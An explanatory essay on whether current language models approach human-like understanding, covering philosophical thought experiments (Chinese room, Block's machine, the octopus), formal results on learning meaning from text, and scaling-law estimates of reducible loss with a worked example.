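# How close current machine-learning systems are to human-like understanding, and whether the distance can be measured

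## What understanding means, and what a distance to it would be

Machine understanding is a topic on the border of computer science, philosophy and psychology. It concerns whether an artificial system can understand the things it works on, such as a language, a physical process or a person, and how anyone could tell. Philosophers were already arguing in 1980 about programs that answered questions on short stories, and much of what they wrote applies with little change to large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and coding agents. Because these models can do far more than earlier programs, people now also ask how close the best machines have come to understanding as people do, rather than only whether a machine understands anything at all. Answering that question requires an account of understanding, and understanding must be something one can be nearer to or further from.

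### How a current model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, at every stage. The weights start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explained in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, and training passes data through the network and corrects the weights until the results are right.

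In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect a very large body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average error of these predictions. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits. An algorithm works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, makes the change, and moves on to the next batch of text. Nobody enters rules of grammar or laws of physics, so if the finished network contains anything like these, it is because they helped to predict text.

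A pretrained network continues documents. Developers train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, in large part by reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or series of actions, each receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores come from human raters and others from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. After this stage the model is no longer purely a predictor of text, so its loss on ordinary prose describes it less completely than before.

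Both stages could go on for much longer than they do, so every model in use comes from a process that developers stopped early. Compute often runs out first. Developers count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the total rises with the number of weights and the number of tokens. Data runs out too, since people have written only so much text, and at some point a company has to release what it has.

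### Systems, targets and accounts

"Do language models understand language?" is a large family of questions. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, rewrite it as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the particular thing it is said to understand. S might be a whole class of networks, one trained model with its weights frozen, the same model with access to the internet, or the model and the person who prompts it together. T might be English syntax, word meanings, or something else. A model could do well on syntax and badly on word meanings, and giving it a search engine might change the verdict on only one of them.

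Chen and colleagues sort existing views of understanding into two families. On a model-based account, understanding something consists in having internal representations or algorithms that fit it. The search for world models is close to this view. A world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of some part of the world and guides the system's output. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what the system can reliably do, regardless of how it works internally. Most testing of AI systems fits this second family, at least on the surface.

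A pair of imaginary programs brings out the difference. Both predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a lookup table, a stored list of inputs and answers with no rule connecting them: one observed distance for one second, another for two seconds, and so on. EQUATION computes

d = ½ × g × t²

where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives 4.9 metres after one second and 19.6 after two. The formula ignores air resistance, so it goes slightly wrong for real objects. On a test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION 76%.

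If understanding is the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION. On a model-based account, EQUATION understands them better, because it contains the relationship between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. This would be true even for a range of cases where the two programs gave identical answers.

An ability-based account can still rank EQUATION above LOOK-UP if the abilities it counts include generalisation, which is correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data (or, here, in the table). When asked about 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP fails because it has no row for 2.5. LOOK-UP's seven-point lead therefore depends on the examiner having asked mostly about times in the table. The two families do disagree, but less than the two test scores suggest, and a good part of the disagreement is about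 which questions to ask.

Each family was partly meant to fix a weakness in the other. A system may contain a representation without using it. Few people would credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if he regularly misapplied it, even if a scan showed the law somehow encoded in his brain. Abilities are general, but any test of them is finite. If EQUATION does well on objects falling in a vacuum, it is unclear whether to credit it with understanding falling objects or only objects falling in a vacuum. Systems can also do well on a familiar test and then do badly when the questions change slightly.

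Some philosophers would add further requirements to either account. One is the right causal history. An image classifier may sort certain pictures into "class 949", and on this view those pictures count as strawberries for the system because the cameras photographed real strawberries and human labellers had strawberries in mind. Causal history could even count in favour of LOOK-UP if its rows came from measurements of real objects falling through air, although it would then support only a narrow claim about those objects, not one about gravity. The other requirement is experience, since perhaps nobody understands grief or love without having felt it. This requirement doesn't readily separate the two falling-object programs, and there is no accepted method for measuring experience. Chen and colleagues leave the choice of account open, but they insist that a test score can amount to understanding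 only on an ability-based account. For any measurement of current models, anyone who holds a different account must treat the score as evidence and defend the inference from it to understanding.

### The Chinese room and the lookup-table machine

Two older thought experiments are meant to show that the right behaviour is not enough for understanding. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was responding to a program from Yale that read short stories about restaurants and answered questions about things the stories left unstated. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book that specifies which shapes to hand back in response to which others. He knows no Chinese, but he becomes so good at following the rules that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He does everything the computer does, yet understands none of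 the stories. Searle argues from this that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

The usual reply is that Searle has asked about the wrong S. The man does not understand Chinese, but the system made up of the man, the rule book and the scratch paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990) that a man who had memorised the rules would be running an interpreter, as computers do all the time. An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program, and what is true of one need not be true of the other. The dispute is unresolved. Searle's opponents think he assumes what he needs to prove, that if the system understood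 Chinese, the man would have to understand it too, and he thinks they assume the opposite.

Searle's passing remark about degrees of understanding matters more to the question of distance than the room itself. He accepts that understanding can be partial, since he understands French less well than English, and German less well still. But he says the computer's understanding is not partial like his German: "it is zero". If he is right, enlarging a network or training it for longer brings it no closer to understanding. His argument also sets no limit on how a program could behave. Searle stipulates that the room answers perfectly, so no test result could count for or against the argument.

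Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, reaches a more modest conclusion with a machine closer to LOOK-UP. Programmers write down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions all make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. It can converse sensibly on any topic for an hour, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of all its clever remarks beforehand. Block concludes that some processes cannot be intelligent, and that what goes on inside is therefore relevant. He does not claim that only brains, or only processes like ours, can be intelligent. Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects even this more modest conclusion in his reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence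 lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes.

The more common objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, and Block gives the arithmetic himself. English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words; suppose, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, so the table would need (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. This seems right about definitions, but it doesn't weaken behaviour as evidence about machines that exist, because a network with finite storage that converses sensibly on arbitrary subjects cannot be using a complete table. It might still be using many partial tables and a stock of shortcuts. Block suggests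 that such a hybrid could be enough to match ordinary people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

### Human-level and human-like

"As people do" is also ambiguous. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) separate two claims that are often made together. A system is human-level at a task if it performs as well as people, by whatever method. It is human-like if it makes similar mistakes to people, is unsure where they are, and gives a similar spread of answers where they disagree. A calculator is far better than human-level at long division but is not human-like. A model that made the same mistakes as a ten-year-old, in the same proportions, would be human-like without reaching an adult's level.

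A machine can also resemble people in how it produces its answers. Ying and colleagues borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical system that carries out those steps. A machine can match people at one of these levels and differ at the others. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), most current systems, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, function like people in their output but produce it through different mechanisms. The paper bases this claim on how the systems were designed, since engineers did not build them to copy human mechanisms. Experiments are still needed to determine what mechanisms a network has developed through training.

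Ying and colleagues also checked whether popular tests could detect human-likeness. They took thirty items from each of nine benchmarks on social and common-sense reasoning and gave them to 117 people. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A system that gave the official answer to every item on that test would score 100% but disagree with the participants more often than not. On subjective tasks like these, a system can therefore become less human-like as its score rises. Ying and colleagues do not extend the finding to fields like mathematical proof, where copying human errors would be no achievement.

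### What a distance would have to be

A distance needs an end point, and "human understanding" of something is not yet specific enough to be one. It could mean the understanding of the average adult or of the best expert, and matching it could mean performing as well or getting there the same way. The benchmark on supportive remarks has at least two possible end points, the official answers and the answers people give, and a system can move closer to one without moving closer to the other.

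It also needs an order, so that we can say which of two systems is closer. Chen and colleagues hold that understanding comes in degrees on every account they describe, but "deeper" means something different on each. On one model-based view, a model that contains Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one that contains only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based account, a system understands more deeply if it succeeds over a wider range of cases, including unfamiliar ones. The two standards can produce contradictory rankings, as they do for LOOK-UP and EQUATION if the test is poor.

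An order without a unit ranks systems but doesn't show how far apart they are. Percentage points aren't necessarily a consistent unit, because the step from 50% to 60% could differ in size from the step from 90% to 100%, where the remaining questions may be hard or just badly written.

The requirement people most often overlook is a reason to think the path is continuous, meaning that more of what has brought a system this far will take it the rest of the way. LOOK-UP can go from 83% to 100% by adding rows, but it will then contain no more of the law of falling bodies than it did at the start. EQUATION could improve by adding a term for air resistance, which would be progress on either account. The scores alone do not distinguish these two kinds of improvement, so anyone who extrapolates from a rising score is assuming that the system resembles EQUATION more than LOOK-UP. If Searle is right,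 no such path exists for a program.

People who say AI is close to human understanding, or far from it, usually have one of four quantities in mind. Distance in compute is how many more FLOP a given method would need to reach human understanding, often expressed as a multiple of what a current run uses. Distance in data is how much more text or experience the method would need, or the ratio of what a machine needs to what a person needs to learn the same thing. Distance in test score is the difference between the system's result and a human one. Distance in years is a forecast of how long AI will take to reach human understanding.

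Distances in compute, years, data and test score do not convert into one another without extra assumptions. Suppose a system needed a hundred times more compute to reach some end point. If the compute in the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, that would take log 100 / log 4, or about 3.3 years. If growth stopped, the distance in compute would be the same, but the system would never reach the end point. Distances in data and test score can also differ. A system that ended up making the same judgements as a child, but needed a thousand times as many examples, would match the child's score while remaining far from the child in data. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) locates the shortfall of current models in "the ability to learn as humans do". Such models could still do very well on tests of what they have already learned.

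All of this applies to one system and one target at a time. A model may understand English syntax better than most people but falling objects less well, and the two gaps need not close together or be measured in the same unit. There may then be many distances, which can be combined into one only if somebody decides how much each target should count. The targets may also be hard to separate. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, asked in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) how far one can disentangle the dimensions of human cognition, including emotions, objectives and embodiment. If human understanding of one thing depends on understanding most others, or on having a body, then a gap that looks small on one target may hide a large one elsewhere.

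Researchers looking at the same systems disagree about nearly all of this. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) hold that current systems are very far off and will stay so. They claim a formal proof that creating human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast to be feasible, and they call any AI systems that appear in the short run "at best decoys". Others think the systems already understand a good deal because they can do such a wide range of things, and Chen and colleagues, who defend no particular account, allow that language models appear to have some understanding of language. Still others doubt that anyone is in a position to say. Keyon Vafa, who tests world models at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that his field is still working out what it would mean for something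 to understand, and that "there's definitely no consensus".

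## Whether unlimited training on text would be enough

Suppose a developer could pretrain a language model on unlimited human text, with unlimited compute, until its predictions could not improve. If that model would understand what the text is about, current models fall short only because they need more of the same training. Otherwise, more training on text would only improve their predictions.

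A perfect predictor of text would give each possible continuation exactly the probability with which people would write it. It would still sometimes guess the next word wrong, because people could continue most sentences in several ways.

### The argument from perfect prediction

The best-known argument that prediction is enough comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In March 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced the token. Sutskever held that people write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a network could deduce all of these from next-token prediction. In another interview that month, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text a projection of the world and said that a network that compresses text very well learns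 some representation of the process that produced the text.

A perfect predictor of text must be sensitive to everything about the world and its writers that affects what they write, whatever the subject. Suppose a document says that a stone fell from a bridge and hit the water after 2.5 seconds, "so the bridge is about". The next words depend on the law of falling bodies, and a predictor that hasn't learned that law would spread its probability over too many numbers. A perfect predictor must also allow for a schoolchild who forgets to halve the result and writes 61 metres instead of 31, and use the rest of the document to infer what sort of writer produced it.

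That seems right, but a system can be sensitive to something without understanding it. If understanding is a kind of ability, little more is needed. The philosopher James Woodward, whose view Chen and colleagues describe, ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. People often write down such questions and their answers, so a perfect predictor of text would have to answer them as accurately as people do.

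On a model-based account of understanding, perfect text prediction does not by itself show understanding. Block's table of conversations, extended to all documents with a probability for each entry, would predict text perfectly without containing a law of falling bodies. Sutskever's point about compression rules out such a table, because a network much smaller than the text it predicts cannot store that text, whereas a short rule can cover many cases in little space. The argument therefore depends on limited storage as well as unlimited training. Even then, it shows only that the network has some compact method, which might not be the one people use.

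Perfect prediction also determines a model's output only for text that people would actually write. Sutskever suggested that a good enough network, if asked what a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive would do, might extrapolate correctly. But no such person has written anything, so two models could both predict human text perfectly and still answer this question differently. The argument from prediction also has no force for someone who thinks understanding grief requires having felt it, because perfect prediction requires only that a model reproduce what people write about grief.

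Sutskever sounded more guarded in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview from November 2025. He still described pretraining data as the world as people project it onto text, but he said models generalise far worse than people and doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He did not retract his earlier argument, which is about a predictor nobody has built, but his doubts are a good reason not to read it as a forecast.

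### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that no amount of text would be enough. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. Understanding an expression means working back from it to that intent. They use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, so it receives only form. Their argument depends on the premise that form alone does not hold enough information to recover what it relates to. If they are right, a language model cannot learn meaning, whatever its design and however long it trains.

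"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. He then cuts the cable and answers A himself. He manages small talk, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, he gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that about similarly worded messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help because he has no idea what sticks or bears are.

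Searle stipulated that his room answers perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that a sensitive enough test would expose a system trained only on form, so their argument is partly testable. They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" One answer to a more elaborate prompt was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the completions gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other contained no number. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model.

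The arithmetic prediction was out of date by the time the paper appeared in July 2020. OpenAI had reported in May that GPT-3, also trained only to predict text, could add two-digit numbers almost without error when the prompt included worked examples. Today's chatbots respond to the bear scenario with ordinary wilderness advice: do not run, back away slowly, look large, and keep the sticks for a last resort. Their answers are limited evidence of what text prediction alone can achieve, because they have also been trained in other ways, and the octopus paper has been online since 2020, so its bear example may have been in their training data.

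The story also conflates two reasons the octopus might fail. He has no contact with bears, but he may also never have intercepted a message about fighting one. Pretraining text includes many accounts by people who survived bear attacks. Bender and Koller answer that the quantity of text doesn't matter, because people constantly form new intentions, and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That assumes he must either grasp meaning or memorise, but he might instead find rules that generalise to new messages. The dispute is over whether such rules would amount to meaning.

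Two of Bender and Koller's smaller thought experiments isolate the premise about form better. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of program output, and must then execute a program. In the other, it trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that the tests are unfair, and their point is that the training data never contained the information needed to pass them.

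In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors gave this criticism its popular name when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They described a model as stitching together sequences of linguistic forms according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. The claim about meaning is the same as in the octopus argument, and new, correct sentences would not refute it, however many a model produced. People often take the phrase to mean instead that models repeat their training text. GPT-3's sums are evidence against that claim, unless every sum was in the training text.

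### What has a proof

Bender and Koller's critics pointed out that real code includes tests. A programmer may write `x = 3; assert x == 3`. The second command stops the program with an error unless x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that pass, so the text contains evidence about what code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could work out from such evidence. Their hypothetical learner can choose any two expressions and any surrounding text, ask whether the two have the same value there, and always get a true answer.

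For some languages, unlimited training on text is enough to learn which expressions have the same value. In simple arithmetic, 2+6 has the value 8 wherever it occurs. The learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order, compare 2+6 with each, and record the position of the first one with the same value. The search always ends because the list includes 2+6 itself. The same search for 4+4 leads to the same position, so the learner can tell that the two expressions are equal. Merrill and colleagues prove that this method works for any language in which an expression's value never depends on its context. The method correctly groups expressions that have equal values, but it doesn't give the learner the values themselves, such as what eight is.

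Most languages are not like that. In Python a name such as `x` can stand for different things in different programs, and English pronouns behave similarly. For such languages Merrill and colleagues construct a case in which the learner must fail:

```
def leq():
    return n < M

print(leq())
```

Each program has an ordinary number in place of `n`, while `M` is the same in every program, may be infinite, and is hidden from the learner. The learner has to work out when `leq()` means the same as `True`. Suppose it asks about n = 1, 10 and 1000, and is told each time that the two mean the same. M could be infinite, in which case they always mean the same, or it could be 1001, in which case they differ from n = 1001 onwards. Asking about more numbers and getting the same answer would not settle the question, because M could still be a finite number larger than any the learner has tried.

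The proof requires the learner to be right in every context and the secret number n to have no upper limit. If n has a maximum, the learner can find the cut-off by repeated halving, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of that maximum. A person who ran these programs and saw what each one printed would also be stuck after any finite number of runs. So the theorem seems to be more about finite evidence for an infinite range of cases than about text in particular. Merrill and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect natural language to be, if anything, harder than code, though they say they have proved nothing about it.

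Real networks show some of the same pattern. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes small models trained on expressions from a logical language. The models could consistently evaluate and compare the expressions when their values never depended on context, but performed substantially worse when some values did and everything else stayed the same.

A more encouraging theorem concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation in which the first is true, as "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with speakers who pick at random among the sentences they believe. After saying that John has at least two cats, such a speaker is exactly as likely to say next that he has at least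 one as to repeat the first sentence, because every speaker who said the first sentence believes both. "John has at least three cats" is less likely to come next, because only some of these speakers believe it. Entailment can therefore be detected from text alone by comparing these probabilities.

Nobody talks like that, so they prove a second version for speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice thought people do. Here x entails y exactly when

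p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x and then y, and $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares saying y twice with stopping after the first time. When the two ratios are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, which means that x already contained it.

The result assumes that the model has the exact probabilities and that speakers gain nothing by telling listeners what they could already infer. Merrill and colleagues calculated that estimating the probabilities by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences for entailments between four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. Networks can estimate the probability of sentences that are not in their training data, so they do not have to count, but in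 2022 the researchers doubted that networks did this well enough.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance, and on broad collections of sentences it worked better for models that predicted text better. The theory assumes that speakers avoid entailed sentences, so these should have had lower probability, but the models mostly gave them higher probability, probably because people repeat themselves. In six bodies of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, whereas speakers who never wasted words would produce at most about 0.001%. The assumption about speakers was wrong, but the probabilities still carried information about entailment, which supports the general idea more than the formula.

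### Meaning without contact

Entailment is a relation between sentences, while Bender and Koller define meaning as a link to something outside language. The theorem therefore counts against their conclusion only if relations within language can make up meaning, or a good part of it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view in 2022, arguing that a word's meaning comes largely from the role its concept plays among other concepts. They held that reference is not essential, since we understand words for things that do not exist and abstract words with nothing to point at. A model whose internal states stood in the right relations to one another would have meaning in this sense, and training on text could plausibly produce such states.

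A pattern of relations among words may fit more than one thing. Bender and Koller cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more Chinese. A rich enough web of relations might allow only one sensible interpretation, but someone would need to show that it does. The octopus could know that coconuts grow on palms, have hard shells and hold milk, and still be unable to pick one out of a row of objects.

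Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied to the octopus argument from a different tradition in the philosophy of language. Hilary Putnam said in the 1970s that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm", because he used the word as his community did. On this view, reference passes from speaker to speaker. A model's training data contains words that people used to talk about elms and coconuts, so the model's words may refer to them too. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière similarly argue that a network's internal states can be about the world if they are causally connected to it through human writers and if training selected them for keeping track of it. Both pairs rely on causal history, but they disagree with Bender and Koller about what kind counts.

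If these replies succeed, referring to something requires little understanding of it. Putnam referred to elms while understanding very little about them, and a model could do the same. The replies would remove an argument that the distance to human-like understanding can never close, but we still wouldn't know how large that distance is.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, disputes the premise that form holds too little information. His reply to the octopus argument, summarised in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024), appeals to the history of physics. Every learner has inductive biases, which are preferences for some patterns over others before any data arrive. No set of biases works for every conceivable problem, but a good set exists for any particular computable one. Whether a learner can work out the process behind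 limited observations depends on what the universe is like, so nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone. Astronomers worked out how planets move without touching one. But they could see the planets, while the octopus has only other people's reports. Guerzhoy's reply therefore shows that the premise needs evidence, but not that text is enough.

### Images, tools and feedback

The octopus argument concerns systems that learn only from text, and the systems people use no longer fit that description. Many current models train on pictures paired with text, which supplies the connection missing from the thought experiment about dogs. Coding agents run the programs they write and receive the output, which was missing from the Java thought experiment. Reinforcement learning makes training also depend on whether a reply was useful. Bender and Koller had already accepted that a system could conceivably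 learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend. They also allow that unit tests give a learner partial grounding, provided somebody has equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

Some kinds of extra data may help more than others. Bender and Koller review evidence that children do not pick up a language from passive exposure. Infants learning English came to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not after Mandarin television or radio. Television has both pictures and words, so a model trained on a fixed collection of captioned images is more like the infants who watched television than those who spent time with a speaker. Training on human feedback is more like learning from a speaker, although raters respond to finished answers and don't share a scene with the model. This evidence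 doesn't prove that a machine must learn as infants do, and Mollo and Millière argue that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

Searle would say that none of these additions helps. In 1980 he replied to a similar suggestion that a camera only passes more symbols into the room. His objection covers every possible input to a program, so no change in training could answer it. Bender and Koller's objection is narrower because it applies to training on only one kind of data. Once other kinds are added, it no longer rules out understanding. The question becomes how much of what speakers mean the data capture, which can be a matter of degree.

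## How far real training stops short of an ideal predictor

Even an ideal predictor of text would have a loss above zero. A real model's loss is higher, and the difference is its reducible loss, the part that more training or a larger model could remove. This distance has a clear end point and a consistent unit, which few other measures of AI have. Nobody has an ideal predictor to compare with, so researchers train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses, and treat the level where the curve flattens out as the ideal predictor's loss.

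### The scaling law

The best-known curve comes from the AI company DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. The largest had about 16 billion parameters, which is another word for weights. Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which the researchers chose so that the formula matched the losses of their models.

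E is the loss of the ideal predictor. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", the average surprise that remains for someone who knows the exact probability of every continuation. A/N^α is the penalty for limited size. A network with N parameters can represent only some ways of assigning probabilities, and even the best of them falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for limited training, because a network trained on D tokens, usually once each, never quite reaches the best setting of its parameters. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. Theoretical results for simpler cases suggested exponents of about a half, but the fit gave 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, so the penalties shrink more slowly. Doubling the number of parameters removes only 21% of the size penalty, and halving the penalty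 takes nearly eight times as many parameters.

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger network and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less text with the same compute.

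DeepMind's advice on training held up better than the constants it published. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that those constants did not fit the published data. They recovered 240 of the original losses from a chart by matching each dot's colour to the chart's scale, and refitted the formula. Part of the problem was rounding. The 2022 paper prints β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gives 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens the difference inflates the data penalty by about 13%. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, while the old ones imply about 70.

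Both sets of constants describe networks that DeepMind trained on its own data by 2022. Different text, tokenization or network design would change all five constants, so neither set gives the loss of a model in use today. They still show how such an estimate works and how fragile it is.

### Compute, text and what the law leaves out

The largest published estimate of the compute used to train any model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks what goes into AI training, published this estimate for xAI's Grok 4 in September 2025. No comparable estimates are public for the closed models released in 2026, so the true maximum may be much higher.

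Text may run short before compute does. The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts that sometime between 2026 and 2032, developers will be training on datasets about as large as the whole stock of public human text. This could happen slightly earlier if they "overtrain", which means training a model on more text than would make the best use of compute, usually to get a small model that needs little compute to run. The first version, posted in 2022, forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026.

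A developer can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that up to about four passes over a dataset lowered the loss almost as much as the same quantity of new text would have, and that further passes soon added little. Villalobos and colleagues suggest synthetic text, which a model generates, as another way to continue. The scaling law gives no definite prediction for either method, because its D counts tokens the network has not seen before and its E belongs to one particular mixture of human text. A model trained on synthetic text learns to predict a different mixture, with a different minimum loss.

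The scaling law also leaves out reinforcement learning, which is now an important part of training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing code without improving its predictions of human text, and the model's loss on ordinary text can even rise. The law therefore measures how far pretraining falls short of perfect imitation, but it is a poor guide to what a finished product can do.

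### A worked example

Training a network with a trillion parameters (N = 10¹²) on twenty trillion tokens of text (D = 2 × 10¹³) would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the largest published estimate. The table applies both sets of constants to this example, with the 2022 set unrounded. Losses are in nats per token. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms rather than base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

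| | Constants of 2022 | Re-estimate of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ideal predictor, E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Size penalty | 406.4 / N^0.3392 = 0.035 | 482.01 / N^0.3478 = 0.032 |
| Data penalty | 410.7 / D^0.2849 = 0.067 | 2085.43 / D^0.3658 = 0.028 |
| Reducible loss | 0.101 | 0.061 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.795 | 1.878 |

The two fits nearly agree about the size penalty, but the 2022 constants give a data penalty more than twice as large as the 2024 constants do. The 2024 re-estimate predicts a higher total loss for the same network but a smaller gap from the ideal, because it also gives a higher estimate of the ideal predictor's loss. The rounded constants printed in the 2022 paper would give a reducible loss of 0.111.

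A reducible loss of 0.061 nats means that the ideal predictor would give the actual next token about 6% more probability than the network does, taking the geometric mean over all tokens. For 0.101 nats it is about 11% more. A small average can hide a serious fault, because much of any text is easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word. A network could match the ideal predictor on 99 tokens out of 100, give the correct token about 400 times too little probability on the hundredth, and have a reducible loss of only about 0.06. If the hundredth token is the one that depends on the law of falling bodies, the network has failed at what we wanted to test.

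Some evidence suggests that the remaining errors concentrate on hard tokens. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared networks that differed only in the random choices made at the start of training. The networks' predictions became more alike as their size increased, but more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict. Networks that disagree about a token can't all be giving it the ideal probability, although disagreement isn't the same as error.

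### From loss to passing for a human author

A reducible loss of 0.061 nats has little intuitive meaning. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed interpreting such a loss by how much text a judge would have to read to tell whether a model or a person had written it. They call this the Direct Approach.

Their ideal judge knows the exact probabilities that human writers and the model would each give every possible next token. The judge starts with even odds that a text came from a human or the model. After each token, the judge applies Bayes' rule by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the human probability to the model probability to the log odds of a human author. When the text is human, the average amount added per token equals the reducible loss. If the model had no reducible loss, the odds would stay even.

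Suppose the judge stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which means odds of nine to one. The logarithm of nine is 2.197. The judge will be right about 90% of the time and wrong about 10% of the time, so the average log odds at the end, counted towards the true source, are 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197, or 1.758. Dividing by the average gain per token gives the expected length:

tokens needed ≈ 1.758 / reducible loss

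For the trillion-parameter network, this gives about 17 tokens with the 2022 constants and 29 with the re-estimate, so the ideal judge would need about a sentence. The formula is rough at such short lengths, since a single surprising token can push the judge well past the threshold. It also assumes that the judge is reading human text. Text from the model gives evidence at a slightly different rate, which depends on how the model continues its own text, and loss on human text does not measure that.

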